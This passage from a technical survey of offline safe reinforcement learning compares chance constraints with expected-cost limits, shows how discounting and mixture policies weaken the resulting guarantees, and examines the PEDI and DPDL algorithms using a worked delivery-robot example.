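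*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011; first published in 2005) defines the risk of a policy as the probability that it ever enters an error state. One example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The reward is the plant's yield, and Geibel and Wysotzki think it inappropriate to express an explosion as lost yield, especially when lives are at stake. A large negative reward would discourage explosions, but the designer would not know how likely they remained. Limiting the variance of the reward would not help, since a policy that heads straight for the error states need not have a higher variance than one that heads for the goal. They therefore treat risk as a second criterion with its own threshold.

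*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) also starts from a chance constraint, which requires the agent to stay in a safe set throughout with high probability. It then replaces that constraint with a limit on an expected sum, because a learner without a model has no straightforward way to optimise a policy against the probability, whereas standard algorithms can handle expected sums. Offline researchers have mostly used expected sums too. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) tabulates six offline methods, five of which limit an expected cumulative cost.

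### One charge, or one for every unsafe step

Suppose the catastrophe is a delivery robot falling down an open stairwell, and its designer sets the cost to 1 at the moment of the fall and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, a job's total cost is 1 if the robot falls and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected cost J_C is the probability of a fall. A theorem that guarantees J_C ≤ 0.015 therefore guarantees that the probability of a fall is at most 1.5 per cent per job.

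Geibel and Wysotzki add an extra state, in which nothing further happens, so that each episode incurs the cost at most once. Entering an error state ends the agent's control, and the cost of 1 applies to the transition from there to the extra state, which can occur only once per episode. If the episode continues after an unsafe event, the state must include a record of that event. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, a binary variable that indicates whether the system has already been in the unsafe set. An offline learner can fill in this variable only if the log keeps whole episodes together, because a single record of a state, an action and the next state does not show whether an unsafe event happened earlier.

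Many designers instead charge 1 at every unsafe step. If N is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, then without discounting

J_C = E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × E[N | N ≥ 1].

The last factor is at least 1, so the expected cost is an upper bound on the probability. Ono and colleagues prove the same bound with Boole's inequality, by which the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Every policy that meets the cost limit therefore meets the chance constraint, but the limit also rules out some policies that meet the constraint.

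How many policies the limit rules out depends on whether unsafe time steps cluster. Ono and colleagues cite a result that, if failures at different time steps are independent, the sum of the per-step risks exceeds the probability of any failure by an amount on the order of the square of the permitted risk. With two time steps that each carry a 0.5 per cent risk, the sum is 1 per cent and the probability is 0.9975 per cent. But a robot that falls down the stairs may stay there, adding to the cost at every time step. If it lies there for 50 time steps on average, a limit of 0.01 on the expected cost allows a fall in only one job out of 5,000.

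The excess caution reduces reward, and Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) bound the loss in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. If episodes run from step 0 to step H and the permitted failure probability is p, the best policy under the cost limit earns at most μpH less than the best policy under the chance constraint, where μ is the rate at which the best reward rises with the number of unsafe steps allowed. The two problems are the same when p = 0 because neither then allows any failure.

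### Discounting and late catastrophes

Charging too often errs on the side of safety, but discounting errs in the other direction. Let T be the step at which the robot falls, with γ^T counted as 0 if it never does. For a single charge on entry,

J_C = E[γ^T].

With discounting, a fall after step 0 adds less than 1 to J_C, so J_C is at most the probability of a fall and usually below it. Geibel and Wysotzki point out the same inequality for their discounted version of risk. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to J_C, so a policy whose robot falls at step 500 of every job meets a limit of τ = 0.01. Chen and colleagues object that cumulative constraints can tolerate violations in every trajectory, and discounting allows this even with an indicator cost.

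The discounted cost still limits the probability of an early fall. Any fall at or before step H contributes at least γ^H to J_C, hence

J_C ≥ γ^H P(T ≤ H), and so P(T ≤ H) ≤ J_C/γ^H.

The inequality also holds if every unsafe step incurs a cost, because the added costs can only raise J_C. Paternain and colleagues prove this version for infinite episodes, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses it for finite ones.

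Suppose an offline theorem holds with γ = 0.99, τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, in unnormalised units, so that J_C ≤ 0.015. The third column of the table gives the resulting bound on the probability of a fall by step H. The last column gives the actual probability for one policy with J_C = 0.015, under which the robot has the same small risk of falling at every step.

| Step H | γ^H | Guaranteed limit on P(T ≤ H) | Probability if the risk per step is constant |
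|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.366 | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 0.134 | 11.2% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.049 | 30.6% | 4.5% |
| 400 | 0.018 | 83.6% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 0.0066 | none (228%) | 7.3% |

The limit is about 4 per cent over 100 steps and passes 100 per cent at step 418, after which it is uninformative. It is far above the values in the last column, but it cannot be tightened without information on when falls happen, because a policy whose falls all happen at step H reaches it.

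Paternain and colleagues interpret a discounted sum another way, by assuming that the job ends with probability 1 − γ after every step. The job then reaches step t with probability γ^t, and J_C is exactly the probability that the robot falls before the job ends. (Their formula has an extra factor of 1 − γ because it uses the probability that the job ends at step t instead of the probability that it lasts at least that long.) With γ = 0.99, such jobs last 100 steps on average. If the robot's jobs do end this way, the 1.5 per cent figure needs no correction. If they all last 500 steps, the correction in the table applies.

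Raising γ gives a more useful limit over 500 steps. At γ = 0.999, the same J_C of 0.015 limits the probability to 2.5 per cent. But the factor 1/(1 − γ)^{3/2} in the error bound for fitted Q evaluation then grows about 32-fold. The reward's discount factor normally has to change too, because the Lagrangian method combines reward and cost into a single penalised reward. Geibel and Wysotzki can guarantee convergence with a discounted reward only if both criteria share one discount factor. As a compromise, they suggest learning with the discounted risk and using the undiscounted risk to decide when the policy has become too dangerous. Offline, the undiscounted risk would need a separate estimate from the logged data.

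The other option is a tighter threshold. To keep the probability of a fall by step H below p, τ + ε must be at most pγ^H. For p = 0.01, that is 0.0037 over 100 steps and 0.000066 over 500. A policy that meets such a limit may not exist. Paternain and colleagues ensure that one does by assuming that some policy has a probability of at most γ^H(1 − γ)p of ever leaving the safe set, which is about one in 27,000 for 100 steps. Their cost counts every unsafe step. If the cost counts only the first entry into an unsafe state, the factor 1 − γ drops out, and a probability of one in 273 is enough.

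Mestres and colleagues trained humanoid robots and drones in simulation with a discounted cost. They knew that an undiscounted cost would satisfy their chance constraint exactly, but found that discounting worked better in practice. They spread the permitted probability p evenly over the steps of an episode and discount that allowance along with the cost. The probability of failure can then be as high as p times the average of γ^{−t} over the episode. At γ = 0.99, this average is 1.7 when the last step is number 100, and 30 when it is number 500. Dividing the allowance by this average restores the guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative.

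### Graded costs

Some costs measure how bad an outcome is. Let Z be the total discounted cost of one episode, so that J_C is the average of Z. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives

P(Z ≥ z) ≤ J_C/z for any z > 0,

because episodes that cost at least z contribute at least z × P(Z ≥ z) to the average.

Suppose the cost is the repair bill, in units of the price of a new robot, and J_C = 0.015. Then at most 1.5 per cent of jobs produce a discounted bill as large as the price of a new robot, and at most 15 per cent produce one a tenth as large. The probability that a single accident does damage worth z, before discounting, by step H is at most J_C/(zγ^H).

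If destruction has a cost of 1, a robot that picks up scratches worth 0.015 on every job has the same J_C as one that is destroyed in 1.5 per cent of jobs and undamaged in the rest, so a theorem about J_C does not distinguish them. If the designer cares mainly about destroyed robots, it makes sense to give destruction its own indicator cost and threshold. An extra constraint adds little work in the algorithm of Le and colleagues.

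### The chance of an unlucky log

All these conversions begin with J_C ≤ τ + ε, which the theorems guarantee only with probability 1 − δ over the random draw of the log. (Several papers on chance constraints use δ for the permitted probability of failure, a different quantity.) If the log is unrepresentative, the learned policy may cause a catastrophe on every job. Before the log is collected, the probability that the first job ends in a fall is therefore at most τ + ε + δ, if a fall is charged once and without discounting. With τ + ε = 0.015 and δ = 0.05, the sum is 6.5 per cent, most of which comes from δ. Reducing δ to 0.001 lowers it to 1.6 per cent and needs few extra records. However, the operator draws the log only once, so if it is unrepresentative, the same bad policy runs every job and the error does not average out.

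### Mixtures with a disastrous member

Even when the log is good, J_C is an average, and Wachi and colleagues describe this type of constraint as concerning "averaged" safety. The average is taken over, among other things, the random draw of a policy from a mixture. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the algorithm returns ten policies with equal weight. If nine never let the robot fall and the tenth always does, the mixture meets the limit exactly. In general, a policy with weight w in the mixture can have an expected cost as high as J_C/w.

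The timing of the draw makes no difference for a single job, but it does over many. If the robot draws a new policy for each job, as the definition of a mixture policy requires, it will almost certainly fall at least once in the first hundred jobs. If a fleet operator instead draws one policy for each robot and keeps it, nine robots in ten never fall and the tenth falls on every job.

A disastrous member can even be part of the optimal solution. Schmid and colleagues construct a problem with two actions. The first has cost 0 and is certain to be unsafe, while the second has cost 1 and is safe half the time. If the required probability of safety is 0.25, the policy with the lowest expected cost chooses each action with probability 0.5, so half the time it takes the action that is certain to be unsafe. They found similar behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely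 with probability 0.6. The standard controller occasionally abandoned a delivery to save battery power, and otherwise took a long, safe route.

The remedy is to minimise the cost of safe trajectories only, so that failing no longer reduces the cost being minimised. In the two-action problem, always choosing the second action then becomes an optimal policy, and it is safe 50 per cent of the time. In the robot simulation, the average cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7. The state must now record the accumulated cost as well as the robot's position, which makes the problem larger. The remedy removes only the incentive to fail, so the controller may still use its whole allowance of risk if that lowers the cost of successful deliveries.

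The simpler option is to derandomise, as Le and colleagues suggest, by running only one member of the mixture. If the mixture's estimated cost is within the limit, at least one member's must be too, though that member may earn little reward. Each member's estimate must now be accurate on its own. To cover a hundred members at once, the learner can require confidence 1 − δ/100 for each, which adds only 4.6 to the logarithm in the formula for the number of records needed. It should then add the error bound to each estimate before comparing it with τ. Otherwise, the selection will favour members whose costs happen to be underestimated from the log.

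### Dangerous starting states

J_C also averages over where jobs begin. Suppose one job in a hundred starts beside the stairwell, where the robot falls 90 per cent of the time, and the other starting states carry no risk. The expected cost is 0.009, which is within a limit of 0.01, even though the jobs that start beside the stairwell put anyone on the stairs in serious danger. If a starting state has probability d_0(s), the risk from that state can be as high as J_C/d_0(s).

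Geibel and Wysotzki instead apply their limit to every state of interest separately. They test it on a 6 × 6 grid with 11 error states along two edges, where a move goes astray 21 per cent of the time. The risk from each of the other 25 states may be at most 0.13. The policy with the highest average value, 0.46, exceeded the limit in two of those states. The policy with the lowest risk met it in all 25 and had an average value of 0.442, so meeting the limit from every state lowered the average value by at most 0.018 in this test. Their algorithm found a policy between the two that also met the limit in every state.

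The drawbacks can be much greater in other problems. Some states may be so dangerous that no policy meets the limit from them, and there may be no single deterministic policy that is best from every state. An offline learner also needs data with better coverage. If a state accounted for 1% of starts and every episode now starts there, the policy can visit later states up to 100 times as often as before. The concentrability coefficient can therefore grow by a factor of 100, and the error bound, which contains its square root, by a factor of 10.

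### Many jobs

The theorems limit the cost of one episode, but robots do more than one job. If each job carries an independent risk p, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n jobs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each job independently has a catastrophe probability of p = 0.001, the probability of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 jobs is about 63 per cent. With p = 0.01, it passes 50 per cent after 69 jobs. The thresholds for Spirit and Opportunity each applied to a single landing, but a delivery service repeats its jobs and could not operate at a 4 per cent risk on each one.

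Jobs in the same building are unlikely to be independent, since several robots may fall on a day when the floor is wet. For the same p, such clustering makes at least one fall less likely than the formula suggests, but the expected number of falls is still np. Even without independence, the probability of at least one fall is no more than np.

To keep that probability below 1 per cent over 1,000 jobs, the risk per job must be about one in 100,000. If each job lasts 100 steps and γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the permitted τ + ε to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The designer loses reward because this limit rules out policies that a looser one would allow. The optimisation also becomes harder. Since costs are never negative, the slack in Slater's condition cannot exceed τ. The general bound on the multiplier is the largest possible total reward, here 1/(1 − γ) = 100, divided by that slack, so it is at least 27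 million. Without more information about the problem, an algorithm has to search the whole range up to that bound. The tolerance ε must also shrink along with τ, which takes far more data.

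## 2021: adding uncertainty penalties to estimated costs

Le and colleagues' algorithm uses its estimates unadjusted even where the log has no records, so their theorem needs full coverage. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) dropped the coverage assumption in *Offline Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Pessimistic Dual Value Iteration*. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Dual Iteration (PEDI), adds an uncertainty penalty to every estimated cost. They knew of no earlier provably efficient algorithm for such problems that assumed nothing about coverage. At the same conference, Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021) presented another offline method for constrained problems in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, but it relies on data from a known baseline policy.

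PEDI can handle any number of costs. A convex function combines them into one objective, and their expected totals must lie in a convex set. An ordinary constrained problem needs only two costs, the lost reward 1 − R and the constraint cost C, both between 0 and 1. The learner minimises the expected total lost reward while keeping the expected total constraint cost at or below τ. Jobs last H steps without discounting, so a bound on a one-off indicator cost needs no correction for events that happen late in a job.

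### Error bars that hold all at once

The learner first uses the log to estimate the transition probabilities, P̂, and the costs, ĉ. An uncertainty quantifier is a set of error bars for these estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the log, it must satisfy

|P̂_h(s′ | s, a) − P_h(s′ | s, a)| ≤ Γ^P_h(s, a, s′) and |ĉ_h(s, a) − c_h(s, a)| ≤ Γ^c_h(s, a)

for both costs and for every step h, state, action and next state simultaneously. Since no total exceeds H, errors in the transition probabilities can change an expected future cost by at most

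Γ_h(s, a) = H Σ_{s′} Γ^P_h(s, a, s′).

The idea comes from *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020), which studied problems without constraints. Online algorithms often add a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration, and Jin and colleagues subtracted it instead. They split the learned policy's shortfall relative to the optimal policy into estimation errors along each policy's path. A valid penalty removes the contribution from the learned policy's path, where estimates tend to be too optimistic because they were used to select the policy.

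Their uncertainty quantifier covers only the value functions that one run of their algorithm computes. PEDI plans many times with different Lagrange multipliers, so Wu and colleagues bound the errors in the model itself, which covers all these runs.

A penalty equal to the largest possible cost is valid everywhere, so the difficulty, as *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, is finding a valid penalty that is small enough to be useful. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a data-dependent penalty where its model is reliable and the maximum penalty elsewhere.

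### Planning from the last step to the first

Each round of PEDI starts with a price λ on the constraint cost. With the price fixed, the problem is an ordinary one, so backward induction works again. The algorithm sets V_{H+1} = 0 and moves from step H to step 1. At each step it computes

Q_h(s, a) = ĉ_h(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P̂_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) + Γ_h(s, a) + Γ^c_h(s, a)

twice, once for the lost reward and once for the constraint cost. It truncates both results to the range from 0 to H − h + 1, the largest total that the remaining steps can produce. In each state it then chooses the action with the smallest sum of lost reward and λ times constraint cost, and V_h records the two totals for that action.

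At step 1, PEDI has a policy π_k and a penalised estimate of its constraint cost, V^C_k. The Lagrange multiplier rises in proportion to the excess if V^C_k is above τ, and falls if V^C_k is below τ. It stays between 0 and a ceiling ρ, which depends on the geometry of the problem. After K rounds, PEDI returns the mixture policy π̂ that gives π_1, …, π_K equal weight.

The method updates the Lagrange multiplier using the penalised cost, so gaps in the logged data cannot lower the multiplier by making an action's estimated cost too low, as can happen in Le and colleagues' algorithm.

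### The untried lift

Suppose a delivery robot makes a single decision at the fork, between the hallway and a goods lift. The log contains no lift trips and 10,000 hallway trips, of which 1,000 were late and 50 ended in an accident. A late delivery loses a reward of 1, an accident has a constraint cost of 1, and τ = 0.03.

We estimate each average by dividing the total by N + 1, where N is the number of records. This slight regularisation gives an untried action an estimate of 0. We use a penalty of 1.5/√(N + 1). Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent records is likely to be from its true value, shows that this penalty is a valid error bar with 95 per cent confidence.

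| Route | Records | Estimated lateness | Estimated accidents | Penalised lateness | Penalised accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| Lift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, the lift appears to be always on time and perfectly safe. It therefore scores higher than the hallway for every value of the Lagrange multiplier, and the multiplier falls to zero because the lift's estimated cost is below τ. If the lift actually wrecks the robot on 30 per cent of trips, the learned policy's accident rate is ten times the permitted rate, even though its estimated rate is zero.

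The penalty raises the lift's two totals to 1.5, and truncation lowers them to 1, the worst possible value. PEDI now chooses the hallway for every value of the dual variable. It would make the same choice if the lift were perfect, because the logged data don't show whether the lift is perfect or deadly.

### The penalised cost as a certificate

Lemma 1 of Wu and colleagues states that, whenever the quantifier is valid, the penalised totals are at least as large as the policy's true totals at every step and in every state. The proof is by backward induction. If the claim holds at step h + 1, then Q_h before truncation is at least the true total, because the penalties at step h are at least as large as the errors in ĉ and P̂. Truncation preserves the inequality because the true total never exceeds H − h + 1.

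Averaging over the rounds gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_C(π̂) ≤ (V^C_1 + … + V^C_K)/K.

(The lemma's last printed inequality compares the violation of the penalised totals with that of the optimal policy, which is zero by definition. The proof of the main theorem needs the learned policy there, so this is presumably a misprint.)

The learner can compute the right-hand side from the log. If it is at most τ, it certifies that the policy meets the threshold. This certificate requires no assumption about coverage and holds even if the Lagrange multipliers have not converged. In the lift example, the right-hand side is 0.020, so the operator can be 95 per cent confident that accidents occur on at most 2 per cent of trips. If the value is above τ, the policy may or may not meet the threshold. The operator can then rerun the algorithm with a lower threshold, an idea that researchers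 developed in 2022 into guarantees of zero violation.

Two later methods use the same principle. *COptiDICE* (2022) found in experiments that constraining a plain cost estimate can lead to severe violations in the real environment, so it constrains an upper confidence bound on the cost. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) applies the principle to a learner that still explores. It adds an uncertainty penalty to the cost to bound the expected cost of a safe fallback policy. The learner switches to that policy before the cost so far plus this bound can exceed the budget.

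The certificate can be very loose for long jobs. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each with two possible next states, and the learner knows every transition probability to within 0.001. Then Γ_h is 20 × 0.002 = 0.04 at each step, and the penalties add up to 0.8 over the job. Guaranteeing even this accuracy with Hoeffding's inequality requires more than three million records per step for a single action. If the cost is an indicator that can occur only once, its total never exceeds 1, so the designer can truncate at 1 and replace the factor H in Γ_h by 1, which reduces the total penalty from 0.8 to 0.04.

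### An angle in place of slack

The certificate does not show how close the policy comes to the best permitted one. Showing this requires the upper bound ρ on the Lagrange multiplier to be large enough that the penalty for violating the constraint outweighs any gain in reward. Earlier proofs derived such a bound from the slack in Slater's condition. Wu and colleagues instead describe the constraint as a target set and measure the violation as the distance from that set. A distance can't be negative, so no policy can satisfy "distance at most zero" with slack.

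They adopt a geometric substitute from *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021), which studied online learning. Each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are its expected lost reward and its expected constraint cost. The achievable points form one set, and the points with constraint cost at most τ form the target set. The condition requires that wherever the boundaries of the two sets cross, the angle between their outward perpendiculars is below some γ_max, which is less than 180 degrees. The ceiling is ρ = 2/sin γ_max.

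At 180 degrees the sets only touch, and a tiny violation can bring a disproportionately large gain in reward. If the gain grew with the square root of the violation, exceeding the threshold by 0.0001 would gain 0.01 of reward, and exceeding it by 0.000001 would still gain 0.001, so no finite penalty per unit of violation would outweigh the gain in every case.

For an ordinary constrained problem, the sine of the angle at the best permitted policy is 1/√(1 + λ*²), where λ* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. So ρ is at least 2√(1 + λ*²), which is always more than 2λ*. If λ* = 10, for example, ρ must be at least 20.1. The user has to know ρ or overestimate it.

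Wu and colleagues also state that any weight above 1 on the violation leaves the solution of the constrained problem unchanged. This cannot hold in general, because with a weight below λ*, some violations gain more reward than they lose to the penalty. Their main theorem avoids the problem by setting the weight to ρ.

### The bound on the violation

For an ordinary constrained problem, Theorem 1 states that if the quantifier is valid, the mixture policy satisfies

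J_R(π̂) ≥ J_R(π*) − (ε_K + U) and J_C(π̂) ≤ τ + (2/ρ)(ε_K + U).

The optimisation error ε_K is proportional to (1 + ρ)H/√K, so more rounds of computing reduce it without any extra data. The other term, which Wu and colleagues call the intrinsic uncertainty, is

U = 2√2 (1 + ρ) Σ_h E_{π*}[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) + max Γ^c_h(s_h, a_h) ],

where the maximum is over the two costs and the expectation follows the best permitted policy π*.

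The penalties along π*'s path matter because the planner could have chosen π* in every round. The policy it chose in each round had a weighted total, including penalties, no higher than that of π*. For π*, this total exceeds the true weighted total by at most twice the penalties along its path.

The factor 2/ρ follows from the inequality v ≤ ξ/(B − λ*) for a near saddle point, with ξ = ε_K + U, B = ρ and λ* at most ρ/2. It also cancels most of the effect of a large ρ on the constraint cost bound. Since (2/ρ)(1 + ρ) is at most 3, a nearly tangential crossing loosens that bound only a little, while the reward bound loosens in proportion to 1 + ρ.

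Theorem 1 holds for any log, but its bound can be too large to be useful. If the lift is the best route, the penalty on π*'s path is 1.5 and the bound on the violation exceeds 8, although no cost in the problem is above 1. The certificate for the same policy is still 0.020. Even if the hallway is the best route, the bound is between 0.08 and 0.13, about three to four times the threshold. The user also cannot compute the bound from the log, because it depends on the path of π*, which is unknown.

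The theorem's proof also limits how pessimistic the certificate can be. The proof bounds the penalised totals before the true ones, so the certificate exceeds τ by at most (2/ρ)(ε_K + U). If the log has good data on π*, the certificate is therefore close to the threshold or below it.

### Features and the 1/√N rate

To handle more states than a table can hold, Wu and colleagues consider linear-kernel problems. In these, each transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state, action and next state, and each cost is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. The learner estimates the unknown weights by regularised least squares. For a cost with feature vector φ, the penalty is

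κ √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ),

where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records for that step. The penalty is small if the log contains many records whose features point in similar directions. In a table, each state-action pair has its own feature, and the formula becomes κ/√(N + 1), the form in the lift example.

Features allow data on other actions to inform the estimate for an untried one. If the designer describes the lift and the hallway by floor surface and width, data from hallway trips can reduce the penalty on the lift. But if accidents in the lift depend on something the features omit, such as a gap at its door, the error bars can fail, and the certificate can then fail too. The theorem also leaves an absolute constant in κ unspecified, so a user who wants a certificate has to work out a value. The main text reports only that numerical experiments showed the algorithm to be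 applicable, without figures that would indicate a practical size for κ. Valid penalties are even harder to construct for general function classes such as neural networks, for which Hong and colleagues rely on concentrability instead.

A coverage assumption comes back only when Wu and colleagues convert the bound into a rate. Suppose that at every step π* visits no state-action pair more than ς times as often as any of the logging policies did. Then, up to logarithmic factors, U is at most of order

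ς κ (1 + ρ) H² √(d|S|/N),

where N is now the number of logged episodes, d the number of features and |S| the size of the state space. The assumption is a form of partial coverage, which a log of expert demonstrations can satisfy. The coefficient ς is outside the square root, though, so doubling it quadruples the number of episodes needed. In Le and colleagues' bound the concentrability coefficient is inside the root, and doubling it only doubles the data.

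### A lower bound on lost reward

Theorem 3 shows that for any algorithm, there is a linear-kernel problem and a log for which the expected ratio of the lost reward to the uncertainty along π*'s path is at least a fixed constant. PEDI's reward bound matches this lower bound up to ε_K and factors that depend on the horizon, the dimensions and the angle.

Jin and colleagues proved the corresponding result for unconstrained problems with a simple construction. An agent makes only one choice that affects its reward, among at least three actions. Each action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, with probability between 1/4 and 3/4, or to a state that gives no reward. Only the first two actions can be best. If the data contain few records of these two, no learner can reliably tell which is better, and a wrong choice lowers the expected reward for the rest of the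 episode.

Theorem 3 concerns only the lost reward, so it does not show that PEDI's bound on the constraint violation is close to the best possible. The two quantities behave differently because a learner can often reduce its constraint cost by giving up reward. For example, if a constraint on a cost that is always zero were added to the construction of Jin and colleagues, every action would satisfy it, but the loss of reward would be just as unavoidable.

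## 2022: zero constraint violation and the least data it needs

The bounds for PEDI and for Le and colleagues' algorithm let the true constraint cost exceed the threshold by a small amount. A learner can remove that excess by aiming slightly below the threshold, which sacrifices a little reward. In *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) used this idea to guarantee zero violation for offline problems with finitely many states and actions. They called their method Deviation-controlled Primal-Dual Learning (DPDL), and they also proved a lower bound on the data that any offline algorithm needs.

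### Aiming below the threshold

Suppose an algorithm guarantees that the true constraint cost is at most 0.01 above the limit we give it. If we give it the delivery robot's threshold of 0.2, the true cost may be as high as 0.21. If we lower the limit by a margin of κ = 0.01, to 0.19, the true cost is at most 0.2.

A 95-to-5 mixture of the best permitted policy and the policy that always takes the hallway has J_C = 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 and J_R = 0.95 × 0.828 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.8271. The robot loses 0.0009 of reward, which is the margin of 0.01 times the true multiplier λ* = 0.09.

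The same argument works for any problem with slack. If the slack is ζ, which equals φ/(1 − γ) in the earlier notation, then mixing in a share κ/ζ of the policy with slack lowers the constraint cost by at least κ. Rewards in DPDL lie between −1 and 1, so the total rewards of two policies differ by at most 2/(1 − γ), and the margin reduces total reward by at most 2κ/φ. For the robot, with φ = 0.02, this bound is 1, more than a thousand times the true loss. The true loss is unknown during learning, so DPDL sets κ = 5φε, which keeps the bound at 10ε.

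### A cap on the density ratio

A margin helps only if it is larger than the error, and gaps in the log can make the error arbitrarily large. PEDI handles these gaps with penalties, while DPDL searches only among occupancy measures whose density ratio is at most ψ at every state-action pair. Chen and colleagues call this restriction deviation control.

In the robot's log, the pair (fork, shortcut) makes up 0.001 of the data. With ψ = 10, a policy may spend at most 0.01 of its time there, so it can take the shortcut in at most 10 per cent of jobs. With ψ = 20, it can take the shortcut in 20 per cent of jobs, as the best permitted policy does. A goods lift that never appears in the log has a data share of zero, so the cap rules it out at either value of ψ.

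DPDL also limits the sum of the density ratios. With S states, A actions and m constraints, the linear program over occupancy measures has an optimal solution with at most S + m positive entries. Some optimal policy therefore uses at most M = min(SA, S + m) state-action pairs. If the density ratio at each of these pairs is at most ψ, the sum is at most Mψ.

The concentrability coefficient C* is the smallest ψ for which some optimal policy satisfies both limits. For the robot, C* is 20. A finite C* is a form of partial coverage.

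### One record per update

DPDL treats the linear program as a game between two players. One player chooses the multipliers λ, which penalize constraint costs as before, and a second set V, with one multiplier per state that penalizes violations of that state's flow equation. The other player chooses x, an estimate of the occupancy measure (without the factor 1 − γ).

The algorithm first counts how often each pair appears in part of the log. This gives an estimate μ̂ of the data distribution, with a small floor so that it never divides by zero. Each round then draws one starting state s₀ and one record (s, a, s′, r, c), computes the weight w = x(s, a)/μ̂(s, a), and makes three updates:

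1. **State prices.** V(s) rises in proportion to w, V(s′) falls in proportion to γw, and V(s₀) falls by a fixed step. A state becomes more expensive if x spends more time there than the flow into it allows.
2. **Constraint prices.** Each λ is multiplied by the exponential of a step size times w(c − (1 − γ)(τ − κ)). It rises if the recorded cost is above the tightened allowance per step.
3. **Occupancy.** x(s, a) is multiplied by the exponential of a step size times [r − λ(c − (1 − γ)(τ − κ)) + γV(s′) − V(s)]/μ̂(s, a). The algorithm then adjusts x to respect the cap.

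(The printed gradient for the third update exchanges V(s) and V(s′), which contradicts the paper's own formula for the Lagrangian.)

The cap keeps w at or below ψ/(1 − γ), so no single record can dominate the updates.

At the end, DPDL averages x over the rounds. In each state, it chooses each action with probability proportional to the averaged entry for that state and action. The result is a single policy that randomises at each state, not a mixture policy.

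### The guarantee

Theorem 4.1 assumes independent records, a known φ, a cap ψ of at least C*, and a policy within the cap that has slack φ/(1 − γ). For any ε up to 1/(10(1 − γ)), DPDL needs a number of records of order

Mψ ln(ψSAm/δ) / (φ²(1 − γ)⁴ε²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, its policy then satisfies

J_C(π̂) ≤ τ for every constraint, and J_R(π̂) ≥ J_R(π*) − O(ε).

For the robot with ε = 0.01, the margin is κ = 5 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.001, so DPDL's target cost is 0.199. The proof shows that errors use up at most 55 per cent of the margin, so the true cost stays below 0.1996. Zero violation still allows the robot to pass the stairwell in almost one job out of five.

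The guarantee on reward is weaker than it looks because the constant hidden in O(ε) is about 11. At ε = 0.01, it allows a loss of about 0.11, which is more than the difference between the shortcut and the hallway. At ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.011, but the formula gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵ records even before including the constant and the logarithm. As with the 2019 theorem, the useful part is how the data requirement grows. It is proportional to the concentrability coefficient, whereas PEDI's bound grows with the square of its own coefficient.

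Chen and colleagues also drop the assumption that records are independent. If the log is one long trajectory, the number of records required is multiplied by the square of the mixing time, along with extra logarithmic factors. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps until the trajectory's state barely depends on where it started. A mixing time of 100 steps means about 10,000 times as many records.

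### When the cap is too low

In practice nobody knows C*. If ψ is too low, the cap excludes every optimal policy and DPDL competes only with the best safe policy that remains. For the robot, the loss is easy to compute:

| Cap ψ | Largest share of shortcuts | Best reward within the cap and the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.8145 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.8190 |
| 20 | 20% | 0.8280 |
| 40 | 20% | 0.8280 |

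The cap can also lead to a constraint violation. The proof limits errors in the flow equations by comparing the algorithm's solution with an optimal policy. If the cap excludes that policy, x may break the flow equations by more than the proof allows, and the policy derived from x may then visit high-cost states more often than x indicates. The paper bounds the resulting violation by the reward lost to the cap, which is 0.009 for the robot at ψ = 10. Its proof gives a tighter bound of φ/4 times that loss.

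An adaptive version starts with a low cap and doubles it. After each run, it uses fresh records to check whether x nearly satisfies the flow equations and whether its estimated cost exceeds the tightened limit by no more than 3φε. With ψ at or above C*, both checks succeed with high probability, so a failure indicates that the cap is too low. If both succeed, x is close to the policy's true occupancy measure and the cost estimate is reliable. An excess of 3φε still leaves 2φε of the margin for estimation error, so the policy is safe. (As printed, the cost check would also reject a policy far below the limit, because it uses the absolute difference. The proof considers only violations.)

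Passing both checks does not show that the cap is high enough for the best reward. The algorithm therefore stops only when two consecutive runs pass and the second brings little extra reward. This works because raising the cap has diminishing returns, so a small gain from the last doubling limits what further increases can add:

J_R(π*) − R(2ψ) ≤ (C* − ψ)/ψ × [R(2ψ) − R(ψ)],

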